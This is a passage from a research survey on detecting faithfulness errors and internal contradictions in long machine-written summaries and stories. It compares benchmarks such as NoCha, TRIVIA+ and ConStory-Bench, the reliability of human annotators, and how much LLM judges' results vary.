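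Readers needed indirect reasoning to reject 50 percent of these claims, and the novel directly contradicted 37 percent. Not every claim in the first group is a discourse-level error. For example, one reader rejected a claim about tension between two characters because their encounter showed none, an inference that requires only one scene. Still, a far smaller share of claims would probably need indirect reasoning in a benchmark made by changing names and numbers.

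Readers could not settle some claims from any single passage in the book. For 107 claims, they could find no quotation for or against. One reader wrote that some sentences were so general that 20 or 30 quotations would have served as evidence. A checker that retrieves a few passages can do little to verify such claims.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the readers. They used 723 claims about seven of the shorter books, 69 of which the readers had marked as unfaithful, and gave the models different kinds of evidence. Claude 3 Opus with the entire book did best, but its F1 on unfaithful claims was only 58.2. If its precision and recall were about equal, it caught 40 of the 69 errors and raised 29 false alarms. Results were worse with five retrieved passages, and worse still with the quotations the readers had picked out. A short quotation may be enough for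 someone who remembers the rest of the novel, but a model given only the quotation lacks that background.

In their comments on whole summaries, the readers often mentioned important omissions. Claim-by-claim labels can't record an omission, although an omission can cause a discourse-level error. In the water-plant summary, for example, the two sentences about night staff contradict each other only because the summary leaves out the seasons.

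### True and false claims in pairs

Several of the same researchers then had readers write claims instead of checking them. The result, which Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) present in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, is a benchmark called NoCha. It has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, all but four of them from 2023 or 2024. One claim in each pair is true, and the other makes a false statement about the same event or character. An example on the website of NoCha concerns a character called Nusis, who examines a key from a wooden chest. According to the true claim, she can't work out what type of portal it opens, and according to the false one, she can. (The "key" is really the cure for a poison.)

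A model receives the whole book with one claim at a time and earns credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly. A program that always answers "true" would judge half the claims correctly but score zero on pairs, while random guessing would score 25 percent on pairs.

GPT-4o, the best of the models that Karpinska and colleagues tested, judged 77 percent of single claims correctly but got both claims right in only 55.8 percent of pairs. Of the 273 pairs it got wrong, it misjudged both claims in only 15. In the other 258, it called both claims true or both false, although exactly one claim in each pair is true. If GPT-4o had based its verdicts on a clear understanding of the event, they would rarely have contradicted each other.

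Even with pairing, a model can still label a claim correctly for the wrong reason. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read. GPT-4o gave a wrong explanation for 22 percent of the claims it had labelled correctly, and the figure for Gemini 1.5 Flash was 66 percent.

People do much better at this task than GPT-4o. New readers who knew the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels on single claims, or 97.4 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy on single claims was 77 percent.

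For 121 pairs, annotators also recorded how much of the book a reader needs to settle them. The table compares six commercial models given the whole book with GPT-4o given only excerpts selected by keyword search. Results are percentages of pairs.

| Evidence needed | Share of the 121 pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
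| One continuous passage | 39.7 | 47.6 | 22.9 | 45.8 |
| The whole book | 47.9 | 41.6 | 25.9 | 41.4 |

As expected, the models did worst on claims that need the whole book, but the gap between these and claims that need one passage is only 6 points and could be chance. The top row rests on just 15 pairs. Perhaps more surprisingly, the models failed on 40 percent of the pairs that one or two sentences can settle. A sentence that belongs to the story is harder to pick out than an unrelated one. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 100 percent on the popular "needle in a haystack" test, which hides an unrelated sentence in a long text, but it scored 40.2 percent on NoCha.

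Given only five excerpts, GPT-4o rejected 90 percent of the false claims but accepted only 34 percent of the true ones because part of the evidence was missing. The true sentence about the pump that lasted six months failed for the same reason.

### Newer scores

By early 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led on the full set of pairs with 67.4 percent, according to *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025). More recent results are hard to compare with this one because Karpinska and colleagues released only a sample about classic novels and keep most of NoCha private to stop developers from training on it. *MiA-Signature* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.4 percent of pairs for a system that uses the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 to search a book in several rounds. The paper's percentages fit a set of 63 pairs, so they probably come from the public sample, and models are likely to know those novels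 already. *ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.4 percent for GPT-5 nano, two small commercial models. These seem to be scores for single claims, where guessing gives 50 percent.

All of these systems are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reported that o3 had already reached 100 percent at 128,000 tokens on Fiction.live, another test of how well models follow long stories. Current models may do far better on NoCha than o1-preview did.

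Pham and colleagues also directly compare claims that people write with claims that a model generates. They had a model produce 19,000 true and false claims from chapter outlines of older novels, at about 5 cents each, and trained small models on them. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 27.9 to 76.0 percent on generated pairs about other books, but only from 16.5 to 32.2 percent on the human-written claims in NoCha. Pham and colleagues think that human readers write about small details that outlines leave out. A detector that does well on model-generated errors may therefore miss much of what a reader would notice.

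### Detectors on errors that models made themselves

Two studies at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics tested detectors against human labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called TRIVIA+. It contains 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions about supplied documents. The models were not told to make mistakes, but 35 percent of the answers are unfaithful.

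A version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned to detect hallucinations had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, which uses errors that a model was asked to write, but 0.663 on TRIVIA+. The best detector on TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, scored 0.694. Flagging every answer as hallucinated would score about 0.52.

All the detectors did worse on long documents. The table gives F1 for three of them by document length. SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree.

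| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

Documents counted as "long" here start at less than two pages, and the longest has 94,000 characters, about half the length of the water-plant report. The drop in F1 may also have more than one cause, because F1 depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If the models hallucinated less often on the long documents, F1 would fall even for a detector that worked equally well at every length.

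Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, set a harder task, in which the detector must describe each error in free text. They argue that existing formats limit which errors can be expressed. This matters especially for discourse-level errors. An editor would learn little from a highlight on "the new north pump" in error (a), while the description "the plant put the old pump back in September" explains the problem. No single highlighted phrase would be enough to show error (d).

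The benchmark by Peisakhovsky and colleagues has more than 1,000 human-annotated examples, and the best of four large models reached an F1 of 0.67. They found two main reasons for the difficulty. The models often flagged details that the output had left out, although they had been instructed to check only what it stated. They also struggled with statements that are true but absent from the source, because these agree with what a model learned in training. If the water-plant summary added that diesel generators need regular test runs, a model might accept the sentence even though the engineers never mention test runs.

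### How accurate one annotator is

These scores assume that the human labels are right. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured the accuracy of their 18 annotators after two rounds of training. A single annotator was right only about 77 percent of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the length of the documents.

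Annotators label single sentences, and an answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence in it is unfaithful. If an annotator's mistakes were independent, all the labels in a five-sentence answer would be right only 27 percent of the time. Human labels therefore become less reliable as texts get longer, just as sentence-level detectors do.

Chen and colleagues therefore collected several votes. In the first round, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, then another two if there was still no clear majority. For the remaining two thirds of the data, the researchers dropped the least accurate annotators and collected three votes per answer.

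Labels produced by a language model are cheaper than human ones, but they can badly distort the results. Chen and colleagues tried using a leading commercial model, whose labels matched the final human ones in about 75 percent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a few examples, had an F1 of 0.929 when scored against these machine-made labels, but only 0.692 against the human ones. The detector and the model that made the labels evidently made many of the same mistakes.

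The readers of novels seem far more reliable than the TRIVIA+ annotators, with 97.4 percent agreement on NoCha. They had read the whole book, and they judged claims that another reader had written to be clearly true or false. The second condition seems to matter a lot, because confirming an error that somebody else has pointed out is much easier than finding it. When people tested the questions for a long-document benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), they usually got only 40 to 60 percent right at the first attempt, but they largely agreed with the correct answers once they saw them.

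Careful labels for long texts are expensive. In FABLES, each claim cost about $1.65 to label and took a reader five to six minutes. At that rate, labeling 750 claims from the water-plant summary once each would cost about $1,240 and take 68 hours, assuming the annotator already knew the report.

### Labels that follow the average

To save money, many benchmarks collect only one label per summary. *Averaging Bias*, a 2026 study by Zhang, Feng and Zhou, tests what such a label means. A summary with two correct sentences and one false one is unfaithful under the strict minimum rule, but a reader judging by overall impression might still call it faithful.

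Zhang, Feng and Zhou had five open language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They then checked whether the minimum or the mean of these verdicts correlated better with the label for the whole summary. The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Average sentences | Correlation, minimum | Correlation, mean | Judges for which the mean fits better |
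|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern, because false alarms distort the minimum much more than the mean. Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated how often a judge would have to be wrong for this explanation to be possible. The limit was 17.5 percent of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2 percent on AggreFact-Other, and all five judges had error rates below these limits. On the other two benchmarks, they found no limit below 50 percent.

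They also looked for the errors directly by selecting summaries labeled "faithful" that had at least one sentence all five judges had flagged. An annotator checked these sentences in up to 25 summaries per benchmark. The last column below multiplies the two results, which gives a rough estimate because a summary can have more than one flagged sentence.

| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed wrong | Implied share of wrong "faithful" labels |
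|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 | about 2% |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 | about 31% |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 | about 4% |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 14% | 24 of 27 | about 12% |

The HaluEval result probably has a different cause from the others. HaluEval's unfaithful summaries contain errors written on request, and its faithful ones are reference summaries that came with the news articles, some with leftover menu text from the website. The 24 confirmed errors show that many of its labels are wrong, but not that an annotator considered a summary and accepted it despite one bad sentence.

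The evidence is weakest for DiverSumm, whose summaries are the longest and so the most relevant to long texts. The minimum fits its labels better by 0.05 for two of the judges, while the mean fits better by 0.14 for another. Only ten flagged sentences could be checked, and half of them were correct. Zhang, Feng and Zhou point out that a small gap doesn't prove the labels are sound. In their simulation of DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal when 40 percent of the labels followed the average. Their warning is fair, but the simulation doesn't show how often labels for long summaries follow the average.

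It is also unclear whether annotators see the errors and excuse them or overlook them. If an annotator notices each false sentence only half the time and then applies the strict rule, a summary with four false sentences will almost always be labelled "unfaithful", and a summary with one will be labelled that way half the time. The labels will then roughly follow the mean, even though no annotator is averaging. Annotators seem likely to overlook errors in long texts, since Frick and Schüler's readers missed many contradictions even in short stories.

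### Ranking detectors by agreement with people

When annotators miss errors, a detector loses points for catching them. Suppose a benchmark has 50 correct summaries and 50 with one false sentence each, and the annotators marked 20 of the faulty ones as correct. A perfect detector would agree with 80 percent of the labels, so it would rank below a detector that missed only those 20 errors and agreed with every label.

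This casts some doubt on earlier comparisons. Laban and colleagues found that the mean worked better than the minimum, but part of its lead could have come from labels that also behave like a mean. A detector trained on such labels may also learn that one error in a mostly correct text is acceptable.

Labelling each sentence separately, as Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou repeated their test at the sentence level, using two benchmarks in which people had labelled each sentence. The labels again followed the average verdict on the claims within a sentence more closely than the lowest verdict, and a manual check found sentences labelled faithful that contained an unsupported claim.

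Sentence labels are also poorly suited to discourse-level errors. An annotator who checks each sentence separately against the source will pass both halves of error (d), just as a sentence-level detector does. The judges that found the wrong labels also assessed each sentence separately, so both the human labels and the estimates of how often they are wrong could miss these errors.

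## Finding contradictions inside a long output

A reader can find error (d) without the source, because sentence 12 of the water-plant summary says two operators are on site at night and sentence 240 says nobody is. But a reader who looks at either sentence alone can't tell which of the other 249 it contradicts.

The simplest method is to run an entailment model on every pair of sentences. A text of $n$ sentences has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The table assumes that the two stories have about 17 words per sentence and that the model wrongly flags one in 1,000 consistent pairs as a contradiction.

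| Text | Sentences | Pairs | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-plant summary | 250 | 31,125 | about 31 |
| Story of 10,000 words | 600 | 179,700 | about 180 |
| Novel of 100,000 words | 6,000 | 17,997,000 | about 18,000 |

A text ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs of statements to compare. If a checker flagged 18,000 pairs in a novel, an editor spending one minute on each would need 300 hours to review them. Even if the novel contained 100 real contradictions and the checker found them all, more than 99 percent of the flags would be wrong.

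Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, use this method as a baseline for detecting plot holes. Their entailment model compares every pair of sentences in both orders, and a story fails if the model labels any pair contradictory. The stories in their main set average only 731 words, or about 43 sentences, which makes 1,806 ordered pairs. If the model wrongly flagged one pair in 1,000, and its errors were independent, 84 percent of stories this long with no contradictions would fail.

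Some contradictions don't show up in any pair. Suppose a summary says that the plant has ten operators, that six of them work only days, and that five work only nights. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't. A 250-sentence summary has about 2.6 million groups of three. Ahuja and colleagues define a plot hole in a way that covers such cases. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of everything that story $f$ states, a statement $\phi_e$ is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies that it is false:

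$$\text{isTrue}(f, \mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi_e\}) \implies \text{isTrue}(f, \neg\phi_e)$$

The definition doesn't limit how many other statements the inference may need, and a fuller version allows the inference to use readers' knowledge of the world. The definition also doesn't identify which statement is wrong. In error (d), both sentences meet the definition equally well.

### What filtering loses

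A checker can reduce the number of pairs to compare by first discarding those that seem unlikely to conflict. Brackin (2026) does this in *Privacy Washing* to find promises in 123 companies' privacy policies that the same policy undermines elsewhere. A policy might promise not to sell personal data, then several sections later describe passing customers' identifiers to advertising partners. Three language models split each policy into short statements and label them as promises or practices. The pipeline keeps the statements that at least two models extracted, then narrows down the pairs.

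| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Pair each promise with each practice in the same policy | 95,585 |
| Drop unsuitable topics and pairs from the same passage | 53,797 |
| Drop pairs about different actors, different uses of data, or stated exceptions | 15,112 |
| Drop pairs with dissimilar wording or meaning | 3,965 |
| Keep pairs that an entailment model labels contradictory | 704 |
| Apply a stricter similarity threshold and send the rest to three LLM judges | 293 |
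| Keep pairs that at least two judges call contradictory | 32 |

The 293 include 30 pairs left over from an earlier run. The last steps show that one false alarm per 1,000 pairs is unrealistic for this kind of text. The entailment model flagged 18 percent of the pairs that reached it, and the judges rejected nine out of ten of the pairs they received. In one rejected pair, the game company Roblox said in one place that it doesn't share video data and in another that it shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. The entailment model gave this pair a contradiction score of 0.9997.

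The losses are harder to see, because nobody normally examines the pairs that a filter discards. In a pilot on an earlier version of the pipeline, the judges also assessed pairs that the entailment model had not flagged. They confirmed 126 contradictions, and 112 of these had scored below the entailment threshold, many of them at exactly zero. If the judges assessed all 1,138 pairs in the pilot, the filter would have removed 94 percent of the pairs and 89 percent of the confirmed contradictions, which is hardly better than removing pairs at random. (One of the judge files behind these figures no longer exists, but a recalculation from the closest surviving file gives almost the same share.)

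Brackin warns that the judges' verdicts are not ground truth, because no human experts have validated them. In the pilot, the judges also disagreed with a human reviewer, who considered 45 of the 71 pairs the entailment model had flagged to be genuine contradictions. The judges confirmed only 14 of the 71, so they must have rejected at least 31 of the 45 the reviewer accepted. The entailment model missed most of the contradictions the judges confirmed.

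An entailment filter might do better on error (d), which is a plain contradiction of the kind entailment models are trained on. Brackin looks for promises that a practice undermines, even if both statements are strictly true. The pilot also compared whole passages, while the later version compares statements of about 10 to 30 words. We don't know whether the shorter text fixed the problem, because the judges saw no pairs below the entailment threshold in any of the later runs.

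In August 2026, Brackin tested the similarity filter separately by re-running the pipeline with other models and having the judges assess every pair that the entailment model flagged, however dissimilar the two statements were. On a second set of policies, from 2015, the judges confirmed 11.8 percent of the pairs below the old similarity threshold and 12.1 percent of those above it. Almost two thirds of the confirmed contradictions were below the threshold. On the 2026 policies, the rates were 5.6 percent below it and 7.8 percent above. The threshold had saved money but had done little to separate contradictions from other pairs. In the water-plant summary, "The control room stands empty from ten to six" would contradict sentence 12 as clearly as sentence 240 does, but it shares hardly a word with sentence 12.

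A language model with a large context window can instead search the whole text for contradictions without a list of pairs. Brackin cites ContraDoc, a 2024 study of self-contradictory documents, as evidence that document-level context helps detection.

### ConStory-Bench

The largest test of this approach is ConStory-Bench, which Li and colleagues introduce in *Lost in Stories*. Its 2,000 prompts are based on stories from public collections, and each asks for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of these, 751 give the model only a minimal plot. The others supply an opening to continue (432), an outline to expand (422), or a beginning and an ending to connect (395).

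The checker, which uses o4-mini as its judge, has four stages:

1. Scan the story once for each of five categories of error and extract passages that may conflict.
2. Compare these passages in pairs and label each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, record the reasoning, both quotations with their positions, and the type of error.
4. Put everything into a standard report, so that a person can look up each quotation.

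The first stage is also a filter, but the model applies it with the whole story in context. To measure what the checker misses, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. The 19 subtypes fall into the categories as follows.

| Category | Subtypes | Examples of subtypes | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 6 | Clashing dates, effects without causes, abandoned plot elements | 60% |
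| Characterization | 4 | Forgotten experiences, abilities that come and go | 61% |
| World-building | 3 | Broken rules of magic, cities that move | 57% |
| Factual detail | 3 | Changed eye colour, names or quantities | 63% |
| Narrative style | 3 | Switches between "I" and "he" | 35% |

Overall, the checker found 550 of the 1,000 errors (55 percent recall) and raised 72 false alarms (88 percent precision). Two professional web novelists found only 14 or 17 percent of the errors; the published figures conflict. This is weak evidence of how well people can do the task, because the writers earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. If the stories were 8,000 words long, reading 100 of them in a day at 250 words per minute would take 53 hours.

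The checker's precision on ordinary stories may also be lower than 88 percent. Li and colleagues print five examples of contradictions it found, and two are doubtful. In one, a narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says "About six years". The checker took the first statement to mean ten years of hitchhiking, but it may only mean that the narrator started around 1990. In the other, the narrator plays music beneath the ruins of an opera house, then describes a night when the opera house was full of anticipation. That night could easily have been before the building fell into ruin.

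### Error density

Longer stories have more room for errors, so Li and colleagues divide by length. If a story has $e$ reported errors and $w$ words, then

$$\text{error density} = \frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a density of 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is its average density across all its stories, and lower is better. The table shows some of the results.

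| Writer | Error density | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

LongWriter-Zero is a model trained to write long texts, and DOME is a system that writes in several steps from an outline. Neither is among the strongest writing systems of late 2026.

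GPT-5 and GPT-4o have the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories are seven times as long, so its error density is much lower. A story with no errors has a density of zero whether it has 800 words or 8,000, so Li and colleagues also rank the models on each prompt by $w/(1+e)$, where $w$ is the story's length and $e$ is its number of errors. This measure rewards length, and GPT-4o drops to near the bottom because it wrote only about an eighth of what the prompts asked for.

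All the error densities are probably too low. A checker that misses 45 percent of planted errors is unlikely to catch a larger share of the subtler ones that models make. The ranking of the models could still be right if the checker missed a similar share of each model's errors.

Dividing by length also assumes that reported errors grow in proportion to word count. Li and colleagues found that they grew roughly linearly, but the correlation between length and errors ranged from 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all these stories were under 15,000 words.

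### Why density falls in longer stories

In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) tried the same kind of check on stories of up to 100,000 words. An early version of their writing system produced stories from 20 prompts at three lengths, and a judge then searched each complete story.

| Story length | Subtypes reported | Subtype density | Contradictions reported | Contradiction density |
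|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.1 | 1.47 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 words | 4.5 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 5.1 | 0.50 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The table has two densities because Li and colleagues' released code counts how many subtypes of contradiction occur at least once in a story, not how many contradictions there are. By that count, density fell about 40 percent from 20,000 to 50,000 words and about another 40 percent from 50,000 to 100,000. Taken at face value, these figures mean the system made far fewer mistakes per page in a novel than in a novella.

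Wan and Chen conclude that the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text, so density falls even if the writing gets no better. The subtype density also falls partly because a story can't have more than 19 subtypes, which limits a 100,000-word story to 1.9 per 10,000 words. Repeated errors of the same subtype, such as changed names, count only once. The contradiction density has no such limit and fell less, by 26 percent and then 31 percent.

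They solve this by checking the same amount of text at every story length. They insert a marker about 10,000 words before the end of the story. The judge still receives the whole story, but it may report a contradiction only if the later of the two passages comes after the marker. They then calculate the density from the word count of this final window, not of the whole story. The window is the last 4 of 40 chapters in a 100,000-word story, and the whole text in a 10,000-word story.

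Density measured within the window no longer falls as stories get longer. Wan and Chen tested one writing method that carries a running summary from chapter to chapter. Between 10,000 and 100,000 words, its density of individual contradictions rose from 9.2 to 11.8 with one language model and from 6.7 to 9.4 with another. Some increase is expected, because the end of a long story has more earlier text to contradict. If the window holds the last 600 of 6,000 sentences, about 3.4 million sentence pairs have their later sentence inside it, 19 times as many pairs as in a complete story of 600 sentences.

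The window covers only the ending, so it misses errors in the middle of a story, where Li and colleagues found they are most common. The exception is one subtype, abandoned plot elements, which the judge looks for throughout the story. Wan and Chen still divide the count by the length of the window, which inflates the density for long stories. Leaving this subtype out lowers all the figures but doesn't change which writing method does better overall at 20,000 words and above.

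### Contradictions 100,000 words apart

The window limits how much text the judge has to search for errors, but the evidence against a sentence may still be 90,000 words earlier. If the judge overlooked distant evidence, long stories would again appear too consistent. Wan and Chen tested this by planting pairs of explicit, contradictory statements in real machine-written stories. They put the second statement inside the window and the first just before the window, halfway through the earlier text, or in the opening chapter, so the two could be as much as 101,000 words apart. Each pair included a unique marker so they could search the judge's report for it automatically.

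The test used 120 stories, 30 at each of four lengths, with one contradiction planted in each. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected all 120 contradictions, however far apart the conflicting passages were, and put 119 in the intended category. In an earlier trial with a weaker judge, recall fell from 93 percent in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53 percent in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words.

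The planting test and the full-story test measure different abilities, so a judge can find every planted contradiction in a 100,000-word story even though full-story counts fall far behind the length. In the planting test, each story contained one conspicuous contradiction, which the judge had to include in its report. In the full-story test, the judge had to list all the contradictions in a novel, most of them subtle. A judge might be able to find any one of 20 contradictions but still stop after listing nine. If the weaker judge also did the full-story test, that would partly explain why the counts fall behind. Planting 5, 10 and 20 contradictions in the same long story would test more directly whether the judge stops too early.

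Wan and Chen caution that the judge's perfect recall doesn't show how many natural contradictions it misses, because the planted statements were explicit and easy to notice. They also planted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other. The judge reported 6 of these pairs as contradictions of the type being tested and 19 as an error of some kind, mostly because the inserted text didn't match the style of the story.

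The judge also tended to report the same contradiction several times, filing each planted one under about four subtypes on average. A contradiction filed under four subtypes adds four to both the subtype count and the count of individual contradictions, so this repetition does not support Wan and Chen's argument for trusting the subtype count more. The subtype count is lower only because it excludes further errors of a subtype that the judge has already reported.

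### Comparing two judges

Both papers report error densities for stories of about 10,000 words, but the densities differ widely. The table uses the subtype count for both.

| | Li and colleagues | Wan and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Prompts | 2,000, of four kinds | 100 with a minimal plot (20 for DOME) |
| DOME | 1.0 | 6.9 and 9.6 |
| Language models writing without a multi-step system | 0.1 to 3.7 | 5.4 and 6.2 |

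Wan and Chen give two values in each row because they tested every method with two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The lowest density in their comparison of five writing methods is 4.5, higher than the worst result Li and colleagues report for any model. Most of the gap must come from the judging, since language models surely didn't become that much less consistent between 2025 and 2026.

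It would be wrong to attribute all of this to the judge model, though. DOME ran on different language models in the two papers. Wan and Chen used only prompts with a minimal plot, which produced the highest error densities for most of the models that Li and colleagues tested. They also changed the judge's instructions, and even a small change can have a large effect. In their first run on 20 stories of 10,000 words, the new instructions had the judge look for errors after a marker that wasn't in the text. When they put the marker before the first chapter, the judge reported nearly three times as many errors. Of the underlying errors that either run found and a manual check confirmed, the judge found 38 percent without the marker and 91 percent with it.

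Both densities are based on reported errors, which differ from the errors actually in a story. Li and colleagues' checker misses many errors, and Wan and Chen's judge reports some that aren't there and others more than once. The figures are useful for comparing writers when the judge and its instructions stay the same. Even then, a judge may favour models from its own family, as Wan and Chen acknowledge for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

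### Plot holes that fit the story

Ahuja and colleagues built their benchmark, FlawedFictions, so that the text around a planted error fits it, as the text around a model's own error usually does. They took short human-written stories and had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo do most of the work:

1. Divide the story into three acts.
2. List the facts that the first act establishes, and keep those of medium importance to the later plot.
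3. Rewrite the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. Show a language model the changed lines and keep the story only if it finds a contradiction in at least four of five attempts.

At least three people then checked each remaining story, and a majority had to agree that the plot hole was real. About 70 percent passed. If the original first act says that a ferryman can't swim, the later acts describe a ferryman who can. The later acts are consistent with each other and conflict only with the first act.

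The main set has 414 stories, half of them with a plot hole. In one task, a model only has to classify each story as having a plot hole or not. In the other, it must also quote the conflicting sentences, and it gets credit if it includes at least one correct sentence from each side of the contradiction. Always answering "no error" scores 50 percent on both tasks.

A second set has 200 longer stories, averaging 2,703 words, and on these almost all the models did little better than guessing whether there was a plot hole. The models included GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the reasoning models more time to think didn't help and sometimes made their results worse. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better. But they were unreliable on this kind of error in stories of only about 160 sentences, fewer than in the water-plant summary and far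 too few to fill their context windows.

Ahuja and colleagues also used their best detector to compare human-written stories with language models' versions of them. It flagged plot holes over 50 percent more often in summaries and over 100 percent more often in modernised retellings. Some of these may be false alarms, since the detector was far from perfect. An increase is plausible for summaries, because an omission can create a contradiction, as in error (d).

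### Overall verdicts on long texts

Many users of LLM judges ask for a score or for the better of two texts, rather than a list of contradictions, and expect the judge to take consistency into account. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such verdicts match those of human experts. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 judging tasks on research reports, scientific surveys, stories, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. The texts average about 9,250 tokens, compared with averages of 94 to 446 in seven earlier benchmarks for LLM judges.

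With no guidance beyond the task, GLM-5.1 agreed with the experts 61 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 60 percent and GPT-5.2 46 percent. These averages combine different kinds of task, some of which allow ties, so guessing wouldn't always score 50 percent. On the story task, where the judge picks the better of two stories and guessing would score 50 percent, GPT-4o-mini scored 51 percent and Qwen3-32B 64 percent.

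The results also changed sharply with the instructions. When GPT-5.2 ranked scientific surveys by their structure, it agreed with the experts on 42 percent of comparisons. Agreement rose to 72 percent when it was given a list of criteria, but fell to 15 percent when it was given both the criteria and reference material. The surveys average almost 29,000 tokens. There are only 41 topics, so chance may account for some of this variation.

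LongJudgeBench doesn't test whether a judge can find contradictions. An expert may prefer a story for its style, and a judge that disagrees about style could still notice that a character's name has changed. In the task closest to error detection, the judge decides whether the final answer of a chain of reasoning is correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right in 60 percent of cases without reference information and in 89 percent with it. A judge looking for contradictions inside a newly written text would have no such reference.

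## Where errors fall in long inputs and outputs

No checker finds every discourse-level error in a long text, so it would help an editor to know where errors are most likely. If most of the errors in the 250-sentence water-plant summary were in its last 50 sentences, the editor could compare those closely with the engineers' report and read the rest quickly. Researchers have looked for such patterns in the input, where a model may overlook some parts of the source, and in the output, where some parts may contain more errors than others.

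### Positions in the input

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes accuracy as following a U shape, high when the answer was near the beginning or the end and low when it was in the middle. The effect became known as "lost in the middle". *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalyses the 2023 data for one model and reports that position mattered more than the number of documents. When the answer came first, accuracy was almost the same with 30 documents as with 10.

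Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (*Not All Needles Are Found*, 2026) tested four models from 2025. They condensed Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* to the lengths they needed and inserted invented facts about the characters, so that no model could answer from memory. Each quiz had ten questions about stated facts, ten that required an inference, and ten about things the text never mentions, to see whether the model would make up an answer. In the main experiment, they put all the invented facts in one paragraph and placed it at ten depths in inputs of ten lengths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

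| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Stated facts, all lengths | Stated facts, longest input | Inferences, longest input | Unanswerable questions, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 87 |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96 | 89 | 88 | 74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 79 | 68 | 48 | 83 |

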